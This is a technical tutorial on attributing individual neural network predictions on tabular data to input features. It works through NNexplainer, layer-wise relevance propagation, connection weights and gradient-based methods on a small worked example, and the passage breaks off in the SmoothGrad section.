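# Attributing Individual Neural Network Predictions on Tabular Data to Input Features

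## The question, the data and a small example network

Feature attribution methods divide one prediction of a trained model among its inputs. In tabular data, each column is a feature, and the inputs are the entries of a single row, such as a loan applicant's income, age and existing debt, or a house's floor area, year of construction and district. A feed-forward neural network turns the row into a number, such as a price or a credit score, and an attribution method gives each feature a share, possibly negative, of that number. A bank can use the shares to tell a rejected applicant which entries lowered her score, and a hospital can use them to check whether a risk estimate depends on blood pressure or on an administrative code.

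The shares describe the network's calculation. A large positive share for income means that income raised this network's output for this applicant. It does not show whether a higher income would make her more likely to repay, which is a separate, causal question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the methods, lists confusion between the two as one of the major sources of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

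Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared models on 51 datasets in *TabArena* and found that the best neural networks, after tuning and with several versions combined, equal or beat gradient-boosted trees, long the default choice for tables. In a later ranking on the same benchmark, reported in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a refined feed-forward network called RealMLP scores 1,476 points, against 1,411 for the best boosted trees and 1,271 for a plain network. "Foundation models", which have already learned from many other tables, hold the top places. Prior Labs, a company that makes such models, still ranks tuned feed-forward networks first on large tables and on tests where the new rows come from later dates or unseen groups, in its report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

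### From weights to a prediction

A feed-forward network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant called the bias term. Training sets the weights and bias terms, which then stay the same for every row. Because the unit adds the bias term whatever the row contains, the term belongs to no feature, which makes it awkward for any method that attributes the whole output to the features.

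The unit then applies a fixed non-linear function to its sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−1) = 0. A unit with a negative sum is inactive. It sends zero to the next layer, even if the row changes slightly. Without non-linear functions, a stack of layers would reduce to a weighted sum of the features, and each feature's contribution would be its term in that sum.

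The gradient at a row lists how fast the output changes for each feature when that feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same at every row. In a ReLU network, it depends on which units are active, so two rows can have quite different gradients. Software that trains networks already computes gradients of the prediction error with respect to the weights. Koenen and Wright (2024) point out in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that gradient-based attribution uses the same procedure to compute gradients of the chosen output with respect to the features.

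In regression, the last weighted sum is the prediction, in units such as euros, days or bicycles. A classifier's last layer produces one weighted sum per class, called the class's logit, and a final function turns the logits into probabilities. A network with two classes can instead produce a single logit z. The probability of one class is then 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 means 50%.

Attribution methods usually explain the logit rather than the probability. Sarpong and Commey explain the logit of the chosen class, and the innsight software, as described in Koenen and Wright's 2023 preprint, leaves out the final activation function by default. This makes sense because the same change in the logit can change the probability by very different amounts. Suppose a feature adds 2 to an applicant's logit. If the logit goes from 0 to 2, the probability rises by 38 percentage points, from 50% to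 88%. If it goes from 4 to 6, the probability rises by less than 2 points, from 98.2% to 99.8%.

With three or more classes, the probability of one class can also rise merely because the score of another fell, since the conversion divides by a total over all classes. The logit avoids both problems, but few people find its scale intuitive. The user also has to choose a class, since each logit has its own attribution.

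### The example network

A network with three features and two ReLU units is small enough to work through by hand and already has most of the difficulties of a large one:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(2·x2 + x3 − x1)

The first unit has weights of 1 on x1, 1 on x2 and 0 on x3, with a bias of −1. The second has weights of −1 on x1, 2 on x2 and 1 on x3, with no bias. The output is twice the first unit's result plus the second unit's result. This is a regression network, so f is the prediction itself.

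The row to explain is (x1, x2, x3) = (3, 1, 0). The average row of the imagined dataset is (1, 2, 1).

| Step | Row to explain (3, 1, 0) | Average row (1, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First unit, weighted sum | 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 | 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 |
| First unit, after ReLU | 3 | 2 |
| Second unit, weighted sum | 2·1 + 0 − 3 = −1 | 2·2 + 1 − 1 = 4 |
| Second unit, after ReLU | 0 | 4 |
| Output f | 2·3 + 0 = 6 | 2·2 + 4 = 8 |

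The prediction for the row is therefore 6, which is 2 less than the output for the average row. How much of that difference is due to x1? Its value is well above its average, and it adds to the first unit's sum and subtracts from the second's. In this row it is large enough to push that second sum below zero. No single weight in the network gives x1's contribution.

### Attribution, completeness and reference point

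An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that assigns one prediction to the features. For the example network it has three entries, φ1, φ2 and φ3. So far any three numbers would do, and many methods therefore aim at completeness, the property that the entries add up to a fixed total. The total comes in two versions:

- φ1 + φ2 + φ3 = f(x), which is 6 for the example row.
- φ1 + φ2 + φ3 = f(x) − f(x′), which is 6 − 8 = −2 if x′ is the average row.

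The reference point x′, which many papers call the baseline, is the row of values against which a method measures contributions. The entries should add up to 6 if the question is where the output comes from, and to −2 if the question is why this row gets a lower output than the average row. In the second case, at least one feature must receive a negative number, even though the prediction is positive.

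A reference can also consist of many rows. The total is then the prediction minus the average output for those rows, which generally differs from the output for the average row. For example, a single ReLU returns 0 and 1 for the inputs −1 and 1, so its average output is 0.5, but its output for the average input, 0, is 0.

Completeness is a weak condition because it constrains only the sum of the attributions. For the example row, (−2, 0, 0) and (50, −40, −12) both satisfy it, since each sums to −2. Infinitely many lists have this sum, so a method needs a further principle to choose among them, and methods differ in which principle they use.

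### One prediction or the whole dataset

All of this concerns a single row, which makes it a local explanation. A global explanation describes how the model uses its features in general, for instance by ranking them over a whole dataset. Koenen and Wright use the linear model to separate the two. Its prediction is

ŷ = β0 + x1·β1 + … + xp·βp

where p is the number of features. The coefficient βi is global, since it is the same for every row, while the product xi·βi is local. If a model of house prices has a coefficient of 2,000 euros per square metre, floor area contributes 100,000 euros to the price of a 50-square-metre flat and 400,000 to that of a 200-square-metre house. Even here β0 is left over, a constant that belongs to no feature.

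Local and global importance differ more in a ReLU network, because a feature may matter in one row and have no effect in another. In the example network, x3 affects the output only through the second unit. At the average row, raising x3 by 1 raises the output from 8 to 9. At (3, 1, 0), the same change raises the second unit's sum from −1 to 0, so the output stays at 6. x3 might well rank high across the dataset, but that ranking would not be a guide to its effect in this row.

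The preprint by Koenen and Wright gives a real-data example of a network that predicts how many bicycles people rent on a given day from five features, including temperature and humidity. For the first day in the data, it predicts 2,994, compared with an average of 4,504. DeepSHAP, a method that compares a row with many reference rows, produces five attributions that sum to −1,416. This is smaller in size than the gap of 1,510 between the prediction and the average, presumably because the software used a sample of 100 days as its reference. Koenen and Wright point to temperature as an influential factor in the low prediction, since it was 8.18°C that day and the mean in the data is 15.28°C.

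For a global view, they draw box plots of the attributions for the first 20 days, with the signs removed, and temperature again ranks as the most important feature. Removing the signs is reasonable for ranking features by strength, but it discards the direction of each effect, which someone asking about a particular day would probably want to know.

### What is peculiar to tables

Much of the work on attribution was developed on images, where every input is a pixel on the same scale. Tables are less uniform. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,030 datasets, lists mixed variable types, different value ranges and missing values among the reasons tables are hard for neural networks. Each of these also complicates attribution. For example, a gradient per euro of income cannot be compared directly with a gradient per year of age, and measuring income in thousands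 of euros instead would multiply its gradient by a thousand.

The values that reach the network also often differ from those in the table. Jiang and colleagues clip most numerical columns at their 5% and 95% quantiles, rescale them according to rank, and fill each gap with the column's average. If an applicant left the income field empty, the network therefore receives an average income, and an attribution method will assign that filled-in value a share of the prediction as it would any other value.

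A network can only process categories that are coded as numbers. For their plain feed-forward network, Jiang and colleagues use one-hot coding for columns with up to 50 distinct values. Each category gets its own input, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. A "district" column with 30 districts becomes 30 inputs with 30 separate shares, and the analyst has to decide how to combine them. In columns with more than 50 values, each category gets a running number. If districts were coded this way, the network would multiply the 7 for district 7 and the 3 for district 3 by a weight as if they were quantities, even though they are only labels.

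Columns also tend to be correlated. Applicants with higher incomes ask for larger loans, so an analyst who substitutes an average income but keeps a very large loan creates an applicant unlike any in the training data. The analyst can instead keep the loan and average the network's outputs over the incomes that usually go with it. Sarpong and Commey note that these two ways of treating a feature as absent agree only when the features are independent, which columns in real tables rarely are.

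Tabular data has no natural blank value. In a picture, a plain background or a blurred copy can stand for missing information, but in a table an age of zero means a newborn, and an income of zero is itself informative. Koenen and Wright warn that an all-zero reference may not be neutral for the prediction and may even lie outside the data. Zero is still a common choice, and Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, showed on tabular data that popular methods are sensitive to the choice of reference.

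### Three families of methods

Weight-times-input methods multiply each feature's value by the weights along its paths through the layers and treat the products as contributions. Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes with each feature, and most then multiply that rate by the feature's value or by its distance from the reference point. Perturbation methods change or remove features, run the network again and infer the contributions from how the output changes.

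Methods of the first two kinds need access to the network's internals, and the simplest of them need only one forward and one backward pass through the layers. Perturbation methods work with any model that returns an output, but they may need many runs, and more as the number of features grows. The methods often produce different lists for the same row, and Sarpong and Commey trace this disagreement largely to unstated assumptions such as the choice of reference.

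## Multiplying weights by inputs, layer by layer

In *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks*, Oh (2025) extends the linear model's terms w_i·x_i, each a weight times a feature's value, to whole networks. The first example is a single unit with weights 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4 and inputs 6, 6 and 10. The terms are 0.6, −1.2 and 4, which add up to the output, 3.4. The first two inputs are equal, but the first raises the output and the second lowers it because their weights have opposite signs.

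In a linear model, the product w_i·x_i doesn't depend on the units of x_i. If a change of units shrinks the value, the refitted weight grows by the same factor. Setting x_i to zero while holding the other inputs fixed lowers the output by exactly w_i·x_i, regardless of the other inputs' values. The product is therefore both a term in the sum and the effect of having that value instead of zero, so both meanings of "contribution" give the same number.

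Hidden layers complicate this because a feature can reach the output along several paths, and an inactive unit blocks the paths through it. In the example network, x1 reaches the output through the first unit with a weight of 1·2 = 2 and through the second with a weight of −1·1 = −1. Its total weight is 2 if only the first unit is active, −1 if only the second is, 1 if both are, and 0 if neither is. All three features affect which units are active.

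### NNexplainer: carrying the inputs forward

Oh's method, NNexplainer, keeps a separate account for each feature while the row passes through the network. It needs the trained weights and the row, and it works as follows:

1. Run the network on the row. For each unit, divide the output by the weighted sum. Oh calls this ratio the transformation rate and sets it to 0 if the weighted sum is 0.
2. Write the row's values on the diagonal of a square matrix, with zeros everywhere else, so that each feature has its own column.
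3. Multiply this matrix by the first layer's weights. The result has one line per unit and one column per feature, and each entry is a weight times a value.
4. Multiply each unit's line by that unit's transformation rate.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every later layer. In a network with one output, a single line remains at the end, with one number per feature.

With ReLU, the transformation rate is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, so Step 4 keeps the lines of the active units and deletes the others.

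Oh's pseudocode takes weight matrices as its input and has no place for bias terms, so the example network has to lose its −1 for now:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(2·x2 + x3 − x1)

For the row (3, 1, 0), the first unit's sum is now 4, the second's is still −1, and the output is 2·4 + 0 = 8.

| Step | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit, weights times values | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
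| Second unit, weights times values | −3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| First unit, times its rate of 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Second unit, times its rate of 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output: 2 × first unit + 1 × second unit | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The output of 8 splits into 6 for x1, 2 for x2 and 0 for x3. As the last column shows, each unit's row first adds up to its weighted sum, which the transformation rate then converts into the unit's output. The next layer weights and adds these outputs just as the network does, so the totals match its values at every stage and the split is complete, however many layers there are.

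The split also depends on the row. At the average row, (1, 2, 1), both units of the bias-free network are active and the output is 10, of which the method assigns 1 to x1, 8 to x2 and 1 to x3. The weight on x1 has fallen from 2 to 1 because the second unit, through which x1 lowers the output, is now active.

Completeness helps catch arithmetic errors. In the supplementary *Algorithm 1 (NNexplainer) Example*, Oh works through a network with four inputs and an output of 0.229, but the listed contributions of 0.078, 0.005, 0.315 and 0.011 add up to 0.409. The third should be 0.3·0.2 + 0.5·0.15 = 0.135, which brings the total to 0.229, so the error seems to be two swapped digits on the slide rather than a fault in the method.

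The transformation rate causes more trouble with functions that do not pass through zero. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), returns about 0.5 for any sum z near zero, so a sum of 0.01 gives a rate of about 50 and a sum of −0.01 gives a rate of about −50. Two nearly identical rows can therefore produce huge contributions with opposite signs, although the unit's output hardly differs between them. At a sum of exactly 0, Oh's convention sets the rate to 0, so the unit's output of 0.5 is left out of the contributions. These problems do not arise with ReLU, or with the "leaky" ReLU of Oh's housing network, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. That constant is the rate for negative sums, so a unit with a negative sum still contributes slightly to the result.

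### LRP-0: the same split run backwards

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It starts with the output and passes it back through the layers until all of it has reached the features. LRP-0 is the simplest rule for dividing what arrives at a unit. Koenen and Wright give it as

r(i←j) = (x_i·w_ij / z_j)·R_j

Here R_j is the amount assigned to unit j, z_j is that unit's weighted sum, x_i is the value it receives from input i, and w_ij is the weight on the connection. The rule divides R_j among the unit's inputs in proportion to each input's contribution to the weighted sum. An input that feeds several units receives the sum of its shares from them.

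In the bias-free example network, the output unit starts with 8. Its weighted sum is also 8, with 2·4 from the first hidden unit and 1·0 from the second, so it passes all 8 back to the first and nothing to the second. The first hidden unit's weighted sum is 4, with 3 from x1 and 1 from x2, so it passes 3/4 of 8, or 6, back to x1 and 1/4 of 8, or 2, to x2. The result is (6, 2, 0), the same as with NNexplainer.

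The two methods agree on any network of this kind, and a little algebra shows why. Let m_j = R_j/z_j be the amount that arrives at unit j, divided by its weighted sum. A hidden unit with output a_j receives R_j = a_j·Σ_k w_jk·m_k from the units k above it. Dividing both sides by z_j gives

m_j = (a_j/z_j)·Σ_k w_jk·m_k

The ratio a_j/z_j is Oh's transformation rate. At the input layer, each feature receives x_i·Σ_j w_ij·m_j. Substituting the formula for m_j layer by layer turns this into a sum over all paths from the feature to the output. Each path contributes x_i times the product of the weights and transformation rates along it. NNexplainer computes the same sum in the opposite direction. Koenen and Wright note that in a ReLU network, the result also equals gradient times input.

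Oh presents NNexplainer as a new method and does not cite the 2015 LRP paper. Because the two methods are equivalent, a decade of work on LRP also applies to NNexplainer, including work on LRP's faults. One fault is that dividing by z_j can give extreme values when z_j is close to zero, which is the sigmoid problem again. The ε-rule, one of the variants Koenen and Wright list, limits this by adding a small number to the denominator.

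Running the calculation backwards also takes fewer operations, because LRP-0 carries one number per unit, whereas NNexplainer carries one per unit for each feature. Oh gives the time for M layers of N units as proportional to N²·(M−1), the same as for a prediction. But multiplying an N-by-N weight matrix by a matrix with p columns takes about p times as many operations as multiplying it by a single list of numbers. The difference would be unnoticeable with 13 features, but with one-hot coding and several hundred inputs, it could matter when explaining every row of a large table. NNexplainer's extra computation shows how the features make up each hidden unit's value, which LRP-0 does not list.

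### Older measures based on weights

People were reading features' importance from network weights long before either method. Most of the early measures rank features for the model as a whole and never look at a row. The best known comes from Garson's 1991 article "Interpreting neural network connection weights". Niño-Adan, Portillo and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Influence on ANN-Based Models Performance*, write it in a compact form: multiply the weight matrices of all layers, take the absolute value of each feature's entry and divide it by the total. For the example network, the product of the matrices is

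- x1: 1·2 + (−1)·1 = 1
- x2: 1·2 + 2·1 = 4
- x3: 0·2 + 1·1 = 1

In this form, Garson's measure gives x2 an importance of 4/6, or 67%, and x1 and x3 17% each. A related measure by Yoon keeps the signs. Software may be more restricted than the formula; one implementation, described in R Documentation's *garson*, supports only networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Olden's connection weights are the raw products with their signs kept, which are 1, 4 and 1 in the example. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance in artificial neural networks using simulated data* (2004), Olden and colleagues compared connection weights with other approaches on simulated data, where they knew the true order of importance. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other approaches. Garson's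 algorithm, the one ecologists used most, did worst. This is better evidence than exists for most attribution methods, but it concerns the ranking of features over a whole dataset, not the division of a single prediction among them.

Niño-Adan and colleagues raise the separate objection that Garson's and Yoon's measures ignore how the analyst scaled the data before training. If the analyst divides a column by its standard deviation, the weight on the original value is the network's weight divided by that deviation. They propose including this factor in the measures. Their test networks are linear because the three hidden units pass on their weighted sums unchanged, so the product of the weight matrices gives each feature's exact weight. This may not hold in a ReLU network, because the product includes paths through units that output zero.

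Multiplying the connection weights by the row's values turns them into a local measure, which Koenen and Wright's software includes. For the row (3, 1, 0), it gives 3 to x1, 4 to x2 and 0 to x3. These add up to 7, but the bias-free network returns 8, because the measure includes the second unit's sum of −1, which ReLU sets to zero. The measure also ranks x2 above x1 (4 against 3), whereas NNexplainer ranks x1 above x2 (6 against 2). At the average row, where both units are active, the two methods agree. The transformation rate therefore restricts the multiplication to the paths that this row uses, instead of including all paths.

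Tchaban, Taylor and Griffin (1998), in *Establishing impacts of the inputs in a feedforward neural network*, had already included the row's values in the calculation, using a measure called the weight product. They were motivated by business people's reluctance to use models whose decisions could not be explained. They tested their framework on a turnover-forecasting network that they had developed with a British retailer from real marketing data, and compared the results with those of a sensitivity analysis.

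### The Boston housing test

Oh tested NNexplainer on the Boston housing data, which has 13 features. Each row describes an area, and the target is the median value of its owner-occupied homes in thousands of dollars, though Oh refers to house prices. Oh scaled the data to a range of 0 to 1 and trained a network with leaky ReLU units for 40 passes through the training data. The mean absolute error on the test set was about $2,330.

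For one row, the network predicts 29.06. NNexplainer divides this prediction as follows, with the largest contributions first:

| Feature | Value in the row | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| rm, average number of rooms | 6.849 | +71.67 |
| ptratio, pupils per teacher | 18.4 | −24.98 |
| b, a formula based on the share of Black residents | 396.9 | +20.61 |
| age, % of homes built before 1940 | 70.3 | −13.05 |
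| dis, distance to employment centres | 3.183 | −10.33 |
| lstat, % of "lower status" residents | 7.53 | −8.56 |
| tax, property-tax rate | 222 | −4.22 |
| nox, nitric oxides in the air | 0.472 | −2.74 |
| indus, share of non-retail business land | 2.18 | +0.542 |
| rad, access to radial highways | 7 | +0.357 |
| zn, share of land zoned for large lots | 33 | −0.201 |
| crim, crime rate | 0.049 | −0.037 |
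| chas, borders the Charles River | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 29.061, which matches the prediction apart from rounding. This suggests that the network has no bias terms, since they would normally make the sum differ from the prediction.

The individual contributions are harder to interpret than their sum. Rooms alone contribute $71,670 to a predicted value of $29,060. The positive contributions total $93,180 and the negative ones −$64,120, so the prediction is what remains after large amounts cancel. If the rooms' term measured everything that rooms add to the prediction, removing it would leave a predicted value of about −$42,600. The contributions may correctly describe the sums inside the network, but they are an odd explanation of why the area has this value.

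Oh also measured importance for the whole model by shuffling one feature's values at a time and recording how much the error grew. Shuffling lstat produced the largest increase, 3.0, followed by dis and rm. In the single row, lstat has only the sixth-largest contribution, but global and local importance can differ.

An interactive plot lets the user adjust one feature and watch the contributions change. When Oh raises lstat in this row from 7.53 to 13.91 and then to 18.55, lstat's negative share grows, the relative influence of rooms shrinks, and that of b rises. Unlike in a linear model, changing lstat can also change the other features' terms, because the new value may switch units on or off and so change the weights on those features. But relative influence can also shift just because the total has changed, so the plot alone does not prove an interaction.

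The feature b is defined as 1,000·(Bk − 0.63)², where Bk is the proportion of Black residents in the town. The row's value of 396.9 equals 1,000·0.63², which corresponds to a proportion of zero. The network therefore adds about $20,600 to its valuation of homes in a town with no recorded Black residents. Attribution methods are useful because they can expose such a term, if the attributed amount is correct.

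### What the test leaves open

The housing data cannot settle whether the number is right, because nobody knows the correct contributions for any row. Checking the sum does not help, since the algorithm produces a complete split by construction. Oh compares the result with LIME and SHAP for the same row, but the three methods define contribution differently, so the comparison cannot show which of them is correct, and one row is a very small sample.

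The journal's referees noticed some of this. In PeerJ Computer Science's *Review History* (2025), one reviewer asked for statistical evidence that NNexplainer is more stable than LIME or SHAP, such as its variability over several runs or datasets. Another wanted more in-depth methods for studying the explanations' accuracy, and a third suggested using different data because the housing dataset is deprecated. All three accepted the revised version.

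Part of the stability claim is true by definition, because NNexplainer has no random step and so returns the same list every time for the same network and row. LIME and some versions of SHAP draw random samples. Returning the same list every time doesn't show that the list is correct. Training also starts from random weights, so a second network with the same error could produce a different list.

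### Classifiers and a surrogate for a random forest

For classification, Oh changes the algorithm only by skipping the transformation rate in the last layer, so it explains each class's logit instead of its probability. Oh's stated reason is that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which makes the contributions too small to see. A stronger reason is that probabilities are always positive, so a negative logit would make the rate negative and reverse the sign of every contribution. With a logit of −1 and a probability of 0.2, for example, the rate is −0.2, and each feature that supports the class would appear to oppose it.

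Oh illustrates the variant on a wine dataset with three classes, where a feature can support one class while opposing another. In the row shown, the network predicts Class 2. The value of proline, a chemical measured in the wine, supports Class 0 and opposes the other two classes. Colour intensity and magnesium also strongly support Class 0, but the features for phenols and alkalinity lower its total. Oh uses this row only to illustrate the plot and does not measure how accurate the variant's contributions are.

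Oh also uses a network to explain a random forest, which averages many decision trees and has no weights to multiply. Oh trained the forest on the housing data, trained a network (called a surrogate) to reproduce the forest's predictions, and then applied NNexplainer to the surrogate. The surrogate's predictions had a correlation of about 0.97 with the forest's. For the same row as before, the number of rooms lowers the surrogate's predicted value, whereas it made by far the largest positive contribution in the first network. Oh concludes that forests and neural networks follow different rules.

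A surrogate can closely match a forest's outputs while combining the features quite differently. For example, if two columns always hold the same value, 2·x1 and 3·x1 − x2 give identical predictions for every row in the table, but only the second formula includes x2, with a negative term. Columns in real tables are rarely identical, but many are correlated, so the same problem can arise. The negative term for rooms might therefore reflect the forest or only the surrogate. Changing the number of rooms in the row and running the forest again would be an easy way to check.

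### The argument in three premises

Oh writes that with this method "the neural network is no longer a black box". The claim rests on an argument that also supports LRP-0 and the local version of connection weights, and it is easier to judge when its premises stand apart:

1. At this row, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs.
2. Each term in that sum is what its feature adds to the prediction.
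3. Zero is the right point to count from.

If all three hold, the terms are the features' contributions and there is nothing left to explain. Later sections test each premise.

The first premise holds for the bias-free example network, where the terms add up to the output: 8 = 2·3 + 2·1 + 0·0. The weights 2, 2 and 0 apply to this row, however, and may not apply to others. With the bias of −1 restored, the terms still add up to 8 but the output is 6, so the attribution must also account for a constant of −2.

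Oh adopts the second premise almost without comment. Because the output is the sum of the products w_i·x_i, Oh treats each product as the contribution of x_i. This is safe in a linear model but not necessarily in a network, as one of Oh's own examples shows. The inputs are again 6, 6 and 10, there are two hidden ReLU units, and the output is 1.36. The method assigns 1.6 to the third input, but setting that input to zero lowers the output by only 0.28, to 1.08. The large value of the third input keeps one unit active and holds the other below zero. When the input is set to zero, the second unit switches on and makes up for most of the loss. Both 1.6 and 0.28 are calculated correctly, so a user who wants to know what the input "adds" has to specify which calculation is meant.

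The third premise, which Oh states in a single remark, is a choice to set the baseline value of the output to 0. The meaning of zero depends on how the analyst prepared the data. In the housing test, scaling to a range of 0 to 1 turns the lowest value of each column into zero, so the +71.67 for rooms is measured from the area with the fewest rooms per home. The −8.56 for lstat also depends on this baseline. When the network puts a negative weight on lstat, every area above the column's minimum gets a negative term, even one with far fewer poor residents than most. If the baseline were the average instead, the same weight would give a below-average lstat a positive term, which would count in the area's favour.

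## What gradients measure

The gradient measures how the prediction responds to small changes in the row, so unlike a contribution, it doesn't depend on a starting point such as zero or the average row. At (3, 1, 0), the example network's first unit is active and its second is not, so the output near this row is 2·(x1 + x2 − 1) and the gradient is (2, 2, 0). Raising either x1 or x2 by 0.1 raises the prediction from 6 to 6.2. The first two entries are equal even though x1 is three times x2, because the feature values affect the gradient only through which units are active.

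In a ReLU network, these rates are exact until a unit switches on or off. Here the second unit switches on once x1 has fallen by 1, x2 has risen by 0.5 or x3 has risen by 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that two networks with the same output for every row have the same gradients, even if their weights differ.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used the gradient of a predicted probability to explain single classifications. The sign of each entry in the gradient shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much. They tested this on 150 iris flowers with four measurements each, using a classifier that separates the species versicolor from two others. The classifier takes a vote among the four most similar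 flowers, which gives no usable gradient, so they first fitted a smooth approximation to it. Petal length and width mattered most. Their gradients had opposite signs for setosa and virginica flowers, because setosa has smaller petals than versicolor and virginica has larger ones, and a feature ranking for the whole dataset would not show this difference.

Baehrens and colleagues note that the gradient is zero where the probability is flat, as it nearly is for very confident predictions. This is another reason to explain the logit instead.

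### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference between sensitivity and contribution with two investments. An investor's capital after ten years is

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar in the second investment returns almost ten times as much as one in the first. If the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the capital is $115,000, of which the first produced $105,000 and the second $10,000. (The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, which does not fit its total.) The gradient is the right guide to where the next dollar should go, but the products of gradient and amount invested show where the capital came from, and the first investment's product is larger.

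Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" and contribution "global". These terms are easy to confuse with the usual distinction between one row and a whole dataset, but both quantities can describe a single row.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, show the same difference in a trained network. They trained a ReLU network on 2,000 rows generated from the formula Y = X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 plus random noise. The gradients for X1, X2 and X4 were close to 1 whatever the features' values. The formula's exact gradient for X3 is 2·X3, so at X3 = −1 it is −2, even though the squared term adds 1 to Y.

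In further simulations with 12 features, the correlations between gradients and the features' true effects scattered around zero for numerical features and were negative for binary ones. This is unsurprising for linear effects, because the true gradient is the same in every row, so any variation in the network's gradients comes from errors in its fit.

Gradients did much better at identifying which features the network uses at all. In a simulation where only 10 of 20 features affected the target, they separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly when the effects were linear. An irrelevant feature has a gradient near zero everywhere, whereas a relevant feature's contribution can be near zero in rows where its value is near zero.

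### Gradient times input

In the investment example, multiplying the gradient by the amounts invested gives the contributions. Gradient times input applies this to a network:

φ_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

where ∂f/∂x_i is the gradient's entry for feature i. Sundararajan and colleagues call the product "a reasonable starting point", since people who debug linear models routinely look at coefficients times feature values, and the gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficients.

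For the example row, the result is (3·2, 1·2, 0·0) = (6, 2, 0). The share of x1 is now three times that of x2. These numbers match those from NNexplainer and LRP-0. They again add up to 8 instead of the predicted 6 because they leave out the bias term.

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of gradient and input as an approximation to the change in output if the input were set to zero. The approximation assumes that the slope at the row stays the same as the input moves to zero. For x² at x = 3, the slope is 6 and the product is 18, but setting x to zero lowers the output by only 9.

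In the example network, setting x2 to zero lowers the output from 6 to 4, as the product of 2 predicts. Setting x1 to zero lowers it from 6 to 2, a fall of 4 instead of the predicted 6, because the second unit switches on as x1 falls and adds 2.

If a feature's attribution is its value multiplied by the gradient, a feature whose value is zero always receives zero, however steep the gradient. *SmoothGrad*, a 2017 paper on smoothing gradients in image classifiers, raises this objection for images, where a black pixel can never receive any attribution. In tabular data, if the analyst has centred each feature on its average, every feature with an average value also receives zero.

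### Flat regions and inactive units

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature network to show how a flat region hides a feature's effect:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network has one feature, x, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though x produced the whole rise. Similarly, if an applicant's income is well above the level at which a credit score stops rising, income could get an attribution of zero even though it might be the main reason for her good score. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradients along the path from a reference point to the row being explained.

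Several features that affect the output can all have zero gradients at once. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a network whose output stops rising once the sum of two inputs exceeds 1. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero.

The second unit of the example network shows a related failure. It adds 4 to the output at the average row, (1, 2, 1), and nothing at (3, 1, 0). The first unit's contribution rises by 2 between these rows, so the prediction falls by 2 overall. But the second unit doesn't affect the gradient at (3, 1, 0). Multiplying each component of that gradient by the feature's difference from the average row, (2, −1, −1), gives (4, −2, 0), which adds up to +2. The sign is wrong because the calculation leaves out the second unit's drop of 4.

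The shares can also jump when a unit turns on or off. The table shows values of x1 on either side of the point where the second unit turns off, with x2 = 1 and x3 = 0.

| x1 | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | 3.99 | (1, 4, 1) | (1.99, 4, 0) |
| 2.01 | 4.02 | (2, 2, 0) | (4.02, 2, 0) |

The output changes by 0.03, but x1's share doubles, x2's share halves, and their order reverses. Two applicants with almost identical entries and scores could therefore receive different main reasons for their scores. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) show the same effect with a single ReLU that has a bias of −10. Just above x = 10, its output is barely positive, but gradient times input assigns slightly more than 10 to x and −10 to the bias.

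*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) connects gradient times input with a much larger group of methods. The group includes every method that satisfies completeness relative to a reference point, gives zero to features that never affect the output, and is linear, meaning that a sum of two models gets the sum of their attributions. For a smooth model, each of these methods equals the gradient times the distance from the reference point, plus a remainder. Under one further condition, the remainder is small when the model has little curvature, and it is zero for a linear model.

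They extend the result to ReLU networks by smoothing them slightly. But a ReLU network bends only where its units switch on or off, and less smoothing makes those bends sharper and the limit on the remainder weaker. In the example above, the remainder must change +2 to −2, so it is twice as large as the difference it helps explain.

### SmoothGrad: averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, start from the observation that the gradients of ReLU networks fluctuate sharply over small distances. Their method makes n copies of the row, adds random noise to every feature in each copy, and averages the gradients:

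SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k)

Here ∇f is the gradient and ε_k is the noise in copy k, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A unit that is inactive at the row but active in some copies now contributes to the average in proportion to how often it is active. With very many copies, the example row gives the following averages.

| σ | First unit active | Second unit active | Averaged gradient |
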